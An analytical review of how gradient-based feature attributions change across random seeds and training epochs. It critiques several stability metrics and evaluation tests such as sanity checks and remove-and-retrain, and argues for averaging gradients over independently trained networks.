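Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, measured how rankings change while a pretrained language model learns a new task, using two small transformers, DistilBERT and MiniLM. The tasks were to tell whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative (SST-2) and whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). Dhayalkar trained each model for five epochs with three seeds and computed explanations for the same 500 validation examples after every epoch.

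The score of each word or word fragment is the absolute value of gradient times input, calculated on the vector that represents it. Explanation drift at epoch t is one minus the Spearman correlation between an example's scores at epochs t − 1 and t, averaged over the 500 examples:

$$D_t=\frac{1}{500}\sum_x\Big[1-\rho\big(E_t(x),E_{t-1}(x)\big)\Big]$$

The measure is 0 if no ranking changes, about 1 if successive rankings are unrelated and 2 if every ranking reverses. One strength is that neither a general shrinking of the gradients nor reweighting between examples affects it, because it compares rankings at single inputs and both tasks have two classes. However, it does not distinguish learning from jitter.

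Dhayalkar then defines the "reasoning stabilization point" as the first epoch at which the average drift over a short window is no higher than a threshold. Dhayalkar uses a window of two epochs and sets the threshold to the median drift of the run. The stabilization point was epoch 3 for both models on both tasks, and also in four further settings with a planted shortcut. In the four settings without a planted shortcut, accuracy at epoch 3 was 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points below its peak. Dhayalkar concludes that explanations become stable early in training.

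The agreement on epoch 3 follows from the definition of stabilisation. Five epochs give four drift values, D₂ to D₅. If drift falls every epoch, the median is the average of the two middle values, (D₃ + D₄)/2. The window starting at epoch 2 averages (D₂ + D₃)/2, which is above the median because D₂ is larger than D₄. The window starting at epoch 3 averages (D₃ + D₄)/2, which equals the median and so meets the threshold. Any run whose drift falls every epoch therefore stabilises at epoch 3, however large the drift is.

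For example, drifts of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have a median of 0.75, so the rule gives epoch 3 as the stabilisation point, even though the rankings at successive epochs are still only weakly correlated. With these settings, the rule returns epoch 2, 3 or 4 for every possible run, so it cannot detect a run that fails to stabilise.

The stabilisation point also depends on how long training lasts. If drift falls steadily over ten epochs, the median of the nine drift values is D₆, and the stabilisation point is epoch 6. Extending the same run from five epochs to ten would therefore move the point from epoch 3 to epoch 6, even though the first five epochs are unchanged. A fixed threshold, such as an average Spearman correlation of 0.95 between epochs, would avoid this problem.

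The drift itself, which Dhayalkar plots for each setting, is better evidence. It dropped early in training and then stayed lower, while accuracy changed little. This supports the claim that rankings change most at the start of fine-tuning. It does not show that the three seeds produced the same ranking, because drift is measured only within each run.

### The planted shortcut

Dhayalkar also tested whether these measurements reveal a shortcut. Dhayalkar assigned each class its own marker and added it to the start of each training example with that label with a probability of 80%. The validation examples had no markers. Dhayalkar then measured the marker's share of the total attribution on 200 training examples that contained it.

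That share peaked near epoch 3 while validation accuracy stayed high, so a model can come to depend on a shortcut without an obvious sign in its accuracy curve. Peak accuracy was still 1.3 to 4.4 points lower than in the runs without markers, a drop that anyone with a clean run for comparison could notice.

The share of attribution revealed the shortcut in this test, but measuring it required knowing which word to look for. The stabilisation point was epoch 3 with and without the markers, so it didn't reveal the shortcut. In ordinary data, the analyst wouldn't know the shortcut in advance and would have to notice an unexpected word rising in the rankings.

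An earlier test was less encouraging. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) used data in which networks had to rely increasingly on a planted feature, such as a watermark, to become more accurate. The feature's share of the attribution should therefore have risen with test accuracy from epoch to epoch. It rose most consistently for SHAP with a watermark, while the trend was weak or noisy for the other saliency methods and feature types. A ranking can therefore stay steady even when the network changes which features it uses.

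### The Explanation Reliability Index across checkpoints

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose the Explanation Reliability Index, a family of scores for different kinds of stability. The version for checkpoints, ERI-M, starts with the average distance between the explanations of one input x at K successive checkpoints:

$$\Delta(x)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}d\big(E_k(x),E_{k+1}(x)\big)$$

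It then converts the distance into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{ERI-M}(x)=\frac{1}{1+\Delta(x)}$$

A score of 1 means that the explanation never changed. The definition also allows networks trained from different seeds to replace the checkpoints. That would mix within-run variation with between-seed variation, so a score is only informative if it is reported with the networks that were compared.

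With some distance measures, shrinking gradients alone can raise the score. Suppose the saliencies of two features change from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.6). The Euclidean distance is 0.57 and the score is 0.64. If both vectors are 100 times smaller, the distance is 0.0057 and the score is 0.99. The ranking reverses in both cases, but the second looks almost perfectly stable. Loss gradients shrink as a network becomes confident, so a late checkpoint could score higher only because its residuals are smaller.

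Cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity, avoids this. It is 0.4 in both cases, which gives a score of 0.71. But that score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because the similarity of 0.64 expected from pure noise gives about 0.74.

Sengupta and colleagues are inconsistent about which distance they use. One table lists an absolute distance for ERI-M, scaled by the size of the first checkpoint's explanation. Even with that scaling, this distance would give better scores to gradients that shrink later in training. Elsewhere they recommend distances that do not depend on scale, and an appendix describes ERI-M as the cosine similarity between the average explanations of consecutive checkpoints.

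Saving checkpoints more often also makes the same training run look more reliable. If an explanation moves steadily over a total distance of 1 during training, five equal steps give an average distance of 0.2 and a score of 0.83. With fifty equal steps, the average distance falls to 0.02 and the score rises to 0.98.

### Checkpoint results for the index

The main results cover brain recordings, motion-sensor data and electricity demand in Norway. For Integrated Gradients, the checkpoint values are 0.68, 0.32 and 0.93. The table presents these values as drift, where larger values mean less stable explanations, but the appendices discuss them as reliability scores. SHAP has a value of −0.29 on the motion data, which is impossible for a distance or a score of the form 1/(1 + Δ). Cosine similarities would fit these values.

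Random explanations had values of 0.60, 0.43 and 0.44 on the same datasets. If the values measure similarity, Integrated Gradients was far more stable than random only on electricity demand, and was less stable than random on the motion data. If they measure drift, random explanations would be more stable than Integrated Gradients on the brain recordings and electricity demand.

For electricity demand, Sengupta and colleagues report that attributions fluctuated in early epochs and then settled. Demand 24 hours earlier, markers of the weekly cycle, and temperature kept the same relative order throughout late training. This is consistent with the network having found a few clearly useful features, but the study used Integrated Gradients rather than plain input gradients.

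Sengupta and colleagues also used the index to choose between checkpoints of a forecasting network with similar validation losses, and repeated this with ten seeds. The chosen checkpoint had the lowest loss in six runs, according to the individual results, although the number given in the text is seven. In the other four runs, its loss was at most 1% to 2% higher than the lowest. The chosen checkpoints' scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.95, with an average of 0.90, slightly below the stated 0.91.

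Using the index to break ties between nearly equal checkpoints seems reasonable, but a high score may only mean that the network has stopped changing. Similarly, Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that is always the same gets a perfect score while providing no information.

*COSE* (2023) argues the opposite, that saliency maps should change as the network learns, and uses SSIM to compare maps from the first epoch onwards. Both views make sense, because large changes are desirable while accuracy is rising quickly but suspicious once the predictions have stopped changing.

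### Changes between stages of training

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. For the first ten epochs they trained only the new classification layers on top of a pretrained network. They then unfroze some of the pretrained layers and trained for ten more. They compared the networks at epochs 8 and 19, using only the 2,430 test images that all three classified correctly at both epochs. This rules out changes that come from correcting a mistake.

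They made heatmaps with two relatives of Grad-CAM, marked the part of each map above 20% of its maximum, and divided the area that both epochs marked by the area that either marked. They also calculated the ordinary correlation between the maps:

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Correlation, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.386 |
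| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.506 |

Elangovan and Ting emphasise that, measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. In their table, ranking the networks by correlation exactly reverses the ranking by overlap for both methods. High overlap may partly reflect large marked areas, since two unrelated regions that each cover 70% of an image would have an overlap of about 0.54. The low correlations suggest that the details of the maps changed considerably, even though the predictions stayed correct.

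The cause is less certain. The maps probably changed mainly because unfreezing the pretrained layers allowed the networks to learn new features. Comparing epochs 18 and 19 would have shown how much the maps change when no layers are unfrozen.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined instructions that the language model Olmo-3-7B-Think had failed to follow at an early checkpoint, and tracked the attributions through twelve later post-training checkpoints. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, changed the attributions most, and the final stage of reinforcement learning changed them less. The share of relevance on the instruction fell fairly steadily, while the shares on the query and on the model's own answer shifted more sharply. Choosing early failures probably exaggerates the change, because later training is meant to correct such cases.

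### How strong the evidence on epochs is

There is much less evidence on epochs than on seeds. The larger seed studies compared two dozen or more networks, while the results across epochs come mostly from a few networks or a few checkpoints, and many use methods other than plain input gradients. These results show that explanations can change a great deal during training, particularly early on or when a new stage begins. They do not establish how often the top features change between two late checkpoints with the same accuracy.

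A fairly simple experiment could answer that question. Researchers could train 20 or more networks from different seeds, save checkpoints throughout, and rank the features by both loss and logit gradients on the same held-out inputs. They would need to compare each checkpoint's rankings with those of the final checkpoint as well as its neighbour, since many small changes can add up to a large one. They could then compare the overlap between late checkpoints of one run with the overlap between seeds.

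## What a ranking from one network can and cannot show

A ranking that changes with the seed or the epoch can still be useful, depending on whether the reader treats it as a description of the network or as evidence about the data.

### The case against relying on one run

Suppose a researcher trains one network and reports its top features as the ones that matter in the data. There is a short argument against doing this:

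1. The researcher offers the ranking as evidence about the data.
2. Evidence about the data should not depend on choices that have nothing to do with the data.
3. The ranking depends on the seed, which has nothing to do with the data.
4. A ranking from one run is therefore not enough.

Experiments on many datasets support the claim that rankings depend on the random seed, although the size of the effect varies a lot. A ranking can depend on the seed and still be good evidence of feature importance if the seed's effect is small compared with the differences between features. An opinion poll also depends on which people the pollster happened to call, but it is still evidence about the electorate because the pollster can work out a margin of error. A single run gives no way to check the size of the seed's effect, so one ranking is incomplete evidence, though not necessarily worthless.

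For example, suppose that 20 of 1,000 genes affect a disease. In each run, a gene that matters has a 60% chance of reaching the top 50, and any other gene has a chance of about 4%. A place in the top 50 therefore raises the odds that a gene matters about fifteenfold. But the list contains on average 12 genes that matter and 38 that don't, and it doesn't show which are which. If these chances are independent between runs, about seven of the 12 would reach the top 50 again in a second run, along with only one or two of the 38.

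*EvoXplain* (2025) treats interpretability as a property of a class of models under retraining rather than of a single trained model. This suits a scientist studying the data, but is less helpful to someone affected by one particular network's decisions.

### When the network itself is the subject

An input gradient does describe a real property of a network. The linear models with weights (0.70, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.70) are different, and a method that gave both the same ranking would hide that. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) treat showing such differences as the purpose of explanations, which can help people tell apart models that perform equally well and choose one to deploy.

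According to this reply, the argument fails at its first step because the ranking is not evidence about the data. The reply is easier to defend for loss gradients, or for gradients of the difference between two logits, than for single-logit gradients, which Srinivas and Fleuret call meaningless on their own.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on what the ranking is for. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, make this case for Shapley values in linear models, and much of their reasoning carries over to gradients. They compare two versions of the Shapley value. The interventional version changes a feature without changing the others. For a linear model it equals

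$$\phi_j=\beta_j\,(x_j-\mu_j)$$

where βⱼ is the feature's weight, which is also its input gradient, and μⱼ is the feature's average. The observational version also counts what a feature reveals about the others, so correlated features share credit.

The two versions can differ on whether a feature matters at all. Chen and colleagues used health records of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The interventional version assigns no credit to body mass index, which is correct for a model that never receives it. The observational version assigns it some credit because it is correlated with features the model uses.

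To debug a deployed model, engineers need a ranking only from that model. If it diagnoses COVID-19 from a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, it doesn't matter that another seed might have produced a network that ignores the tag. But to decide whether to repair the training data or just replace the network, the engineers would also need to know how often the shortcut returns after retraining, which takes several training runs to measure.

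A ranking from one network can partly explain a refusal of credit. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by an interventional and an observational method, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the observational ranking can place features that the model hardly uses near the top. An applicant who asks what would have changed the decision therefore needs a ranking based on the model that made it.

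Even then, the applicant should be careful with the advice. Sarpong and Commey warn that gradient methods do not in general measure causal effects. A gradient describes a change in one feature with the rest held fixed, but paying off a loan changes several entries in a credit file at once. The refusal itself may also depend on the seed, even if the explanation is accurate, as the conflicting predictions for German Credit customers suggest. If the bank retrains its network before the applicant reapplies, the advice may be out of date.

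The reply fails for finding biomarkers, because a biologist gains little from knowing which of two interchangeable genes one model picked. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group and ignore the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one at every position in the list.

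Hancox-Li (2020) argues in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* that robustness is desirable to the extent that people want explanations to capture real patterns in the world, and that explanations that aren't robust can create a moral hazard in some settings. For example, a bank with twenty equally accurate networks could deploy the one whose refusals are easiest to defend.

### Agreement on a feature unrelated to the label

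Repeating a ranking with other seeds addresses only the error that comes from the choice of seed. A feature that has no relation to the label may still rank high in every network.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) gives a simple case. One feature contains the signal z, which determines the label, plus background noise η. The other contains only the noise:

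$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta$$

Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers the signal exactly, so a linear model that fits z will have weights of 1 and −1, whatever the seed. The two features get the same saliency, although x₂ on its own contains no information about the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Standardising the features hardly helps. If the noise has three times the standard deviation of the signal, the scores are 3.16 and 3.00. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), several more elaborate methods also reduce to the weights when the model is linear, so they have the same problem.

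*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical dependency with the label. That rule is sensible for a list of biomarkers but would be bad for auditing the model, which needs x₂. With the same noise level, x₁ alone has a correlation of only 0.32 with the signal.

### Randomisation tests

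A ranking can also be stable because it does not depend on what the network has learned. An edge detector, for example, is a fixed filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, so its output for a given photograph is the same for every seed and epoch. That output often looks like a good explanation because objects have edges.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed two tests to detect methods that behave like this. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method explains what a network has learned, the maps compared in each test should be very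 different.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed tests of whether a saliency map depends on the network's weights and training labels. Guided Backpropagation failed. It computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they still highlighted the handwritten digit when the network had been trained on shuffled labels. This method would probably have done very well in a comparison between seeds, because its maps depend so little on the weights.

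In maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the Spearman correlation of absolute values with the original maps stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so the bird's outline remains whatever the gradients are. Anyone who measures agreement between seeds on absolute scores should therefore also measure agreement with an untrained network. The two figures can be nearly equal, as they were for the text classifiers that Zafar and colleagues tested.

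Failing the test is less conclusive than it seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to recognise the shape and another the digit. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the right object for each network and gave clearly different maps for a random one. When a photograph contains only one object, a map has few other places to highlight, so the maps for trained and random networks may look similar.

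*Playing the network backward* (2026) repeats the weight-randomization test with several methods and also compares the paths attributions take back through the layers. The paths changed as soon as the first layer was randomized, but some of the maps kept their structure. Two networks can therefore produce similar maps from very different calculations.

Passing the weight test is weak evidence too. The method passes even on an untrained network, because the gradients depend entirely on the random weights and drawing new ones changes the ranking completely. The test shows that a ranking depends on the weights, but not that it depends on anything the network has learned. Training on shuffled labels with the same seed is a better test of that. If the ranking barely changes, most of it comes from the starting weights or the inputs.

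### Gradients that highlight an empty region

A trained network's gradient can mislead even when training has succeeded and all seeds give the same ranking. Shah and colleagues built the BlockMNIST dataset to show this. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

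The networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost no predictions. Yet the logit gradients highlighted both the digit and the pattern. When Shah and colleagues put the digit at the top of every image, the gradients highlighted only the digit. They call the effect feature leakage, where the gradient at one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images.

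Suppose each input has ten entries, all zero except one of the first five, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The sum of the first five entries classifies every input correctly, and its derivative is 1 for each of the five, including the four that are zero. Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. For a slightly noisy form of the data, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose loss gradient is equally large at every position that can carry the signal and zero elsewhere. Networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

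The gradient is accurate in this example, because changing any of the five entries would change the output. But it does not show where the evidence is in this input. *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?* (Yasin, Hare and Marcu, 2024) also distinguishes sensitivity, which a gradient measures by definition, from importance.

Leakage does less harm to rankings averaged over a dataset. In the ten-entry example, such a ranking correctly puts the five entries that can carry the signal above the five that never do. Leakage is a serious problem for explaining single images, and retraining with other seeds would not reveal it, since they could easily produce the same error.

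### Removing features and retraining

If a ranking finds the informative features, removing the top ones should make the task harder. Simply deleting pixels and running the same network again is a poor test, however, because the network has never seen images with holes in them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore trained new networks on the altered images. Their test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), has four steps:

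1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure their accuracy. A larger drop means a better ranking.

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had an accuracy of 76.7%. Removing a random 90% of the pixels reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images still reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the original network had not been trained on images with missing pixels, rather than because information was lost.

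Hooker and colleagues report that removing the pixels with the highest gradients reduced accuracy less than removing random ones, on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. That ranking used signed gradients, which puts pixels with large negative derivatives at the bottom. When they squared the gradients, which gives the same order as the absolute values usually used for saliency, the ranking did slightly better than random. People often cite the first result as proof that gradients are worse than guessing, but it applies only to the signed ranking.

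Shah and colleagues changed the test to compare the two ends of a ranking. They trained some new networks on images containing only the highest-ranked pixels and others on images containing only the lowest-ranked ones, using absolute gradient values for the ranking from the start. On house numbers from street photographs, the top pixels in a simple network's ranking gave higher accuracy than the bottom ones. On Fashion-MNIST, the simple network's gradients were about as good as a random ranking. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the lowest-ranked pixels gave higher accuracy whenever the images kept less than 40% of their pixels.

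All these tests can misjudge interchangeable features. If two features contain the same information, removing one doesn't reduce accuracy, because the new network can use the other. If networks trained from two seeds rely on different copies, both would appear to have ranked a useless feature first. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend removing features in several stages, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is removed.

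Another problem is that replacing the missing pixels with a fixed colour leaks information, because a grey patch shaped like a bird still shows that there was a bird. A later test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), changes how pixels are removed to reduce this leak. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) lists several proposed corrections.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that affects both tests. They removed half the pixels from each photograph in a set of bird images, without using a network to choose which ones. Retrained networks reached 28% accuracy when the missing pixels formed one randomly placed rectangle and 71% when they were scattered at random. Scattered pixels are easy to fill in from the pixels around them, so a method that produces smooth maps has an advantage over plain gradients, whose maps are speckled.

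Song and colleagues blurred the maps of nine methods and baselines. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Mask shape could also affect the comparison by Shah and colleagues, but the direction is unclear.

A toy example from the same work shows the limits of ROAR. The data have two features, each a coin flip, and the label equals the first. A ranking that always puts the first feature on top gets a perfect score, because removing that feature leaves nothing to predict the label from, yet the ranking contains no information about any network. Song and colleagues present this as a flaw, which it is for debugging, but the fixed ranking is correct for a scientist who wants to know what matters in the data. *GANMEX* (2020) also notes that, because of retraining, ROAR tests whether a method finds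 the key features of the dataset more than whether it describes a particular model.

### The coral study

Victor's study of heat-stressed coral, in the version of November 2026, turned a neural network's ranking into a list of candidate biomarkers. The data come from a five-week experiment that kept some fragments of the Hawaiian coral *Montipora capitata* at about 27.5 °C and others about 3 °C warmer. Only 13 samples, all from one colony, had all four types of measurement. Six came from the heated tanks and seven from normal tanks or the sea.

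Victor studied vertical federated learning, in which several laboratories train a joint model without sharing their raw data. Each laboratory holds one type of measurement and trains an encoder, a small network that compresses its measurements into 64 numbers called an embedding. A server combines the four embeddings and predicts whether the sample was heat-stressed. To choose measurements, each laboratory scored feature j by how strongly it affected the 64 numbers $h_1,\dots,h_{64}$, averaged over the N training samples:

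$$s_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{64}\left|\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j}(x_n)\right|$$

The laboratories kept 1,300 of the 90,579 measurements in total, in one version 325 each. Victor repeated the selection with 20 seeds, leaving out each of the 13 samples in turn, and compared the lists using the Nogueira index (0 for random lists, 1 for identical ones):

| Type of measurement | Number | Gradient lists, different seeds | Gradient lists, one sample exchanged | t-test lists, one sample exchanged |
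|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | 62,038 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Proteins | 4,054 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Metabolites | 12,055 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Microbes | 12,432 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.70 |

A t-test scores each measurement by the difference between the two groups' averages, relative to the spread within the groups. Its lists necessarily had an index of 1.00 between seeds, because a t-test uses no random numbers. Exchanging one training sample for another is a fairer comparison, and the t-test was much more stable there too. Its lists were still far from perfectly stable, even though the two training sets shared 11 of their 12 samples.

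The gradient lists were no better for prediction either. Victor measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random heat-stressed sample higher than a random unstressed one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Measurements used | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 90,579 | 0.869 |
| 1,300 chosen by gradient | 0.927 |
| 1,300 chosen at random | 0.936 |
| 1,300 chosen by t-test | 0.965 |

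None of the differences from the full set was statistically significant. The t-test lists came last under another form of cross-validation, so 13 samples are too few to rank the lists reliably. The networks did better than almost all networks trained on shuffled labels, so they had learned a real relationship between the measurements and the labels. The most likely explanation is that heat stress affects thousands of measurements, so almost any 1,300 of them are enough to predict it. A list can therefore predict well even if its measurements are no more informative than the rest.

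The evidence supports Victor's conclusion that the lists can't serve as biomarkers, but it is weaker evidence about input gradients in general. The score is the gradient of an embedding, not the loss, so a measurement can score highly by changing an embedding value that the server's classifier ignores. The laboratories also computed the score after only 20 training steps at a learning rate of 0.00005. A loss gradient from a fully trained network might have given more consistent lists, though with so few samples there is little reason to expect good lists.

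It is also uncertain whether the rankings come mainly from the random starting weights, as Victor suggests. Lists that shared a seed and 11 of 12 training samples still had an index of only 0.14 to 0.30, so the starting weights can't fully explain the instability. Victor's settings also imply that the starting weights in the first layer of the gene encoder were very small, with a standard deviation of about 0.0006, while 20 training steps could have moved each weight by up to 0.001. Computing the lists before training, with the same seeds, would show how much of the ranking was there from the start.

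Earlier versions of the study claimed that the gradient-based method stabilised training and that an ordinary federated model did no better than chance. Victor withdrew these claims because of a separate error. The program chose the best checkpoint of each run by its AUROC on a single validation sample. AUROC needs samples from both groups, so the program returned 0.5 every time and kept the first eligible checkpoint. That checkpoint came after one training step for the ordinary model and after 21 for the gradient-based method. When Victor trained every model for 50 steps, the ordinary model scored 0.842 and the gradient-based one 0.807 on the test used in the earlier versions.

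The unstable rankings did not cause that error, and correcting it did not make them stable.

### Choosing a seed or epoch after seeing the ranking

The coral program picked its checkpoints by accident, but an analyst can also pick one for the ranking it produces. If a feature reaches the top five in only 10% of training runs, an analyst who trains 20 networks has an 88% chance of finding at least one where it does. If two interchangeable features are equally likely to rank higher, an analyst who trains with five seeds has a 97% chance of seeing the preferred order at least once. Saved checkpoints provide more rankings to choose from without further training, but neighbouring checkpoints are so similar that they add fewer chances than their number suggests.

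Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, studied a broader form of this practice, in which an analyst searches among accurate models for one with a convenient explanation. The name plays on p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. For each of 23 tabular datasets, Sharma and colleagues noted which feature had the highest SHAP values in a standard random forest. They then searched automatically for a more accurate model in which that feature was no longer in the top three. A search aimed at this goal succeeded on 15 datasets, taking less than six minutes on 14 of them. In heart disease data, they could also reverse the apparent effect of height.

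These searches changed the type of model and its settings, so they don't measure how much changing the seed alone can affect the results. Changing the seed gives an analyst less freedom, but it is harder to notice because readers are more likely to question an unusual model than a particular seed.

Sharma and colleagues found that features are easier to manipulate when they share information with other features, and they say that manipulation without a loss of accuracy is impossible when all features are independent. That claim seems too strong for small datasets, because when there are more features than examples, many different rankings can fit the data equally well even if the features are independent.

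An analyst who sees an odd feature at the top of the ranking might suspect that training went wrong, train the network again, and stop once the list looks sensible. Even if the analyst acted honestly, the published ranking would then partly reflect what they expected to find. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has done this in a published study.

The simplest protection is to fix the seeds and the rule for choosing a checkpoint before computing any rankings, then report the results for every seed. The rule could select the last epoch, or the one with the lowest validation loss if the validation set is large enough. A public plan written in advance makes this easier to verify, but Sharma and colleagues point out that it must also cover the models and settings. An analyst who fixed only the seed could still adjust the learning rate until the ranking changed.

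If a paper reports only one run, a reviewer with the data and code can retrain the network many times with new seeds and plot the distribution of the feature's score, which Sharma and colleagues call an explanation histogram. A reported score higher than those from 99 new seeds would occur by chance 1% of the time. The histogram can't expose every selective choice. When two interchangeable features each come first in half of the runs, either order looks typical, even if the analyst picked it on purpose. But the plot would still show that the order depends on the seed, so a reader could disregard the order.

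## Averaging over independently trained networks

An analyst who has retrained a network with several seeds to see how much its ranking varies can also average the networks' gradients. Each network's gradients combine a part that all the networks share with a part that depends on the seed, and averaging shrinks the seed-dependent part. Woerl and colleagues call this marginalisation. The average estimates the mean gradient over every seed the training procedure might have used, with each trained network as one random sample.

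### The procedure

1. Fix the data, the architecture, the settings and the rule for choosing a checkpoint, then train M networks that differ only in their seed.
2. Compute every network's input gradient at the same held-out inputs and for the same class.
3. Divide each network's gradients by their average length over all those inputs.
4. At each input, average the M gradients feature by feature, keeping the signs.
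5. Take absolute values, average them over the inputs if one ranking is needed, and report how much each feature's score varies between networks.

Using the same class matters when the networks disagree about the label. In a two-class problem, the gradient for one class usually points opposite to the gradient for the other. If each network's gradient were for its own predicted class, the gradients for a feature that all the networks use in the same way could cancel out. Black and colleagues avoid this by computing every gradient for the class that most of the networks predict.

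The division in step 3 stops one network from dominating the average. Suppose three networks have gradients of (1, 2), (1, 2) and (10, 4). The plain average is (4, 2.7), which ranks the first feature higher, although two of the three networks rank it lower. Dividing each gradient by its length first gives an average of (0.61, 0.72), which ranks the second feature higher. Each network has one divisor for all inputs, rather than one per input, which preserves the difference between inputs to which the network is highly sensitive and inputs to which it is barely sensitive. Woerl and colleagues average the gradients without this division.

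The standard deviation across M networks measures how far a single network's score typically lies from the average, so a reader who plans to use one network needs this figure. Dividing it by √M gives the standard error, which measures how far the average probably lies from the mean over all seeds. A reader who plans to use the averaged ranking needs the standard error instead.

### The square-root law

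At a given input, write network m's gradient for one feature as μ + εₘ, where μ is the mean over all seeds and εₘ is that network's deviation from it, with variance σ². If the runs are independent, the deviations are unrelated, and

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu+\varepsilon_m)\Big)=\frac{\sigma^2}{M}$$

The noise therefore shrinks as 1/√M while μ stays the same, so the signal-to-noise ratio grows by a factor of √M. Woerl and colleagues put the gain at 5.5-fold for 30 networks and 7-fold for 50. Their image networks had individual ratios of 0.44 to 0.59, so an average over 30 of them should have a ratio of about 2.4 to 3.2. Correcting for the noise left in the estimated signal lowers this range slightly, to about 2.2 to 3.1.

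The same reasoning predicts how similar two independently built averages will be. If the gradients of two single networks have a cosine similarity of c, the averages of two separate groups of M networks have a similarity of about

$$c_M=\frac{Mc}{1+(M-1)c}$$

For those photographs, c is about 0.16 to 0.26, so two averages of 30 networks would have a similarity of 0.85 to 0.91. Reaching 0.95 would take roughly 55 to 100 networks in each average. Averaging 4 networks halves the noise of a single network, and averaging 16 halves it again.

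Woerl and colleagues also plotted the length of the average gradient as they added networks. It dropped quickly and then levelled off, as it should when independent noise cancels. But this levelling off is weak evidence that the average is accurate. At a ratio of 2.4, the remaining noise is about 41% as long as the shared part, but it adds only 8% to the length of the average because the two are roughly perpendicular.

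### Signed gradients and absolute values

Saliency is the absolute value of the input gradient, so averaging the networks' saliencies gives a different ranking from averaging their gradients first and then taking the absolute value. Adding more networks does not remove the difference.

Suppose that across seeds the gradient for feature a follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half the networks respond to a in one direction and half in the other. The gradient for feature b has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, so nearly every network responds to b in about the same way. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 is

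$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80\,\sigma$$

Averaging absolute values therefore gives a score of 0.80 for a and 0.50 for b, so a ranks first. Training more networks makes this order more certain. A single network ranks a above b about 62% of the time, while an average of absolute values over 30 networks does so more than 99% of the time. If the analyst instead averages the signed gradients over 30 networks and then takes the absolute value, a typically scores about 0.15 and b still scores 0.50, so b ranks first.

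The floor of 0.80 standard deviations also shrinks less extreme differences. If a feature's mean is half its standard deviation, which is about the ratio in the photograph experiments, its average absolute gradient is 0.90σ, only 12% more than that of a feature with no shared signal. A map made this way can look clean and reproducible while mostly showing where the networks' gradients vary.

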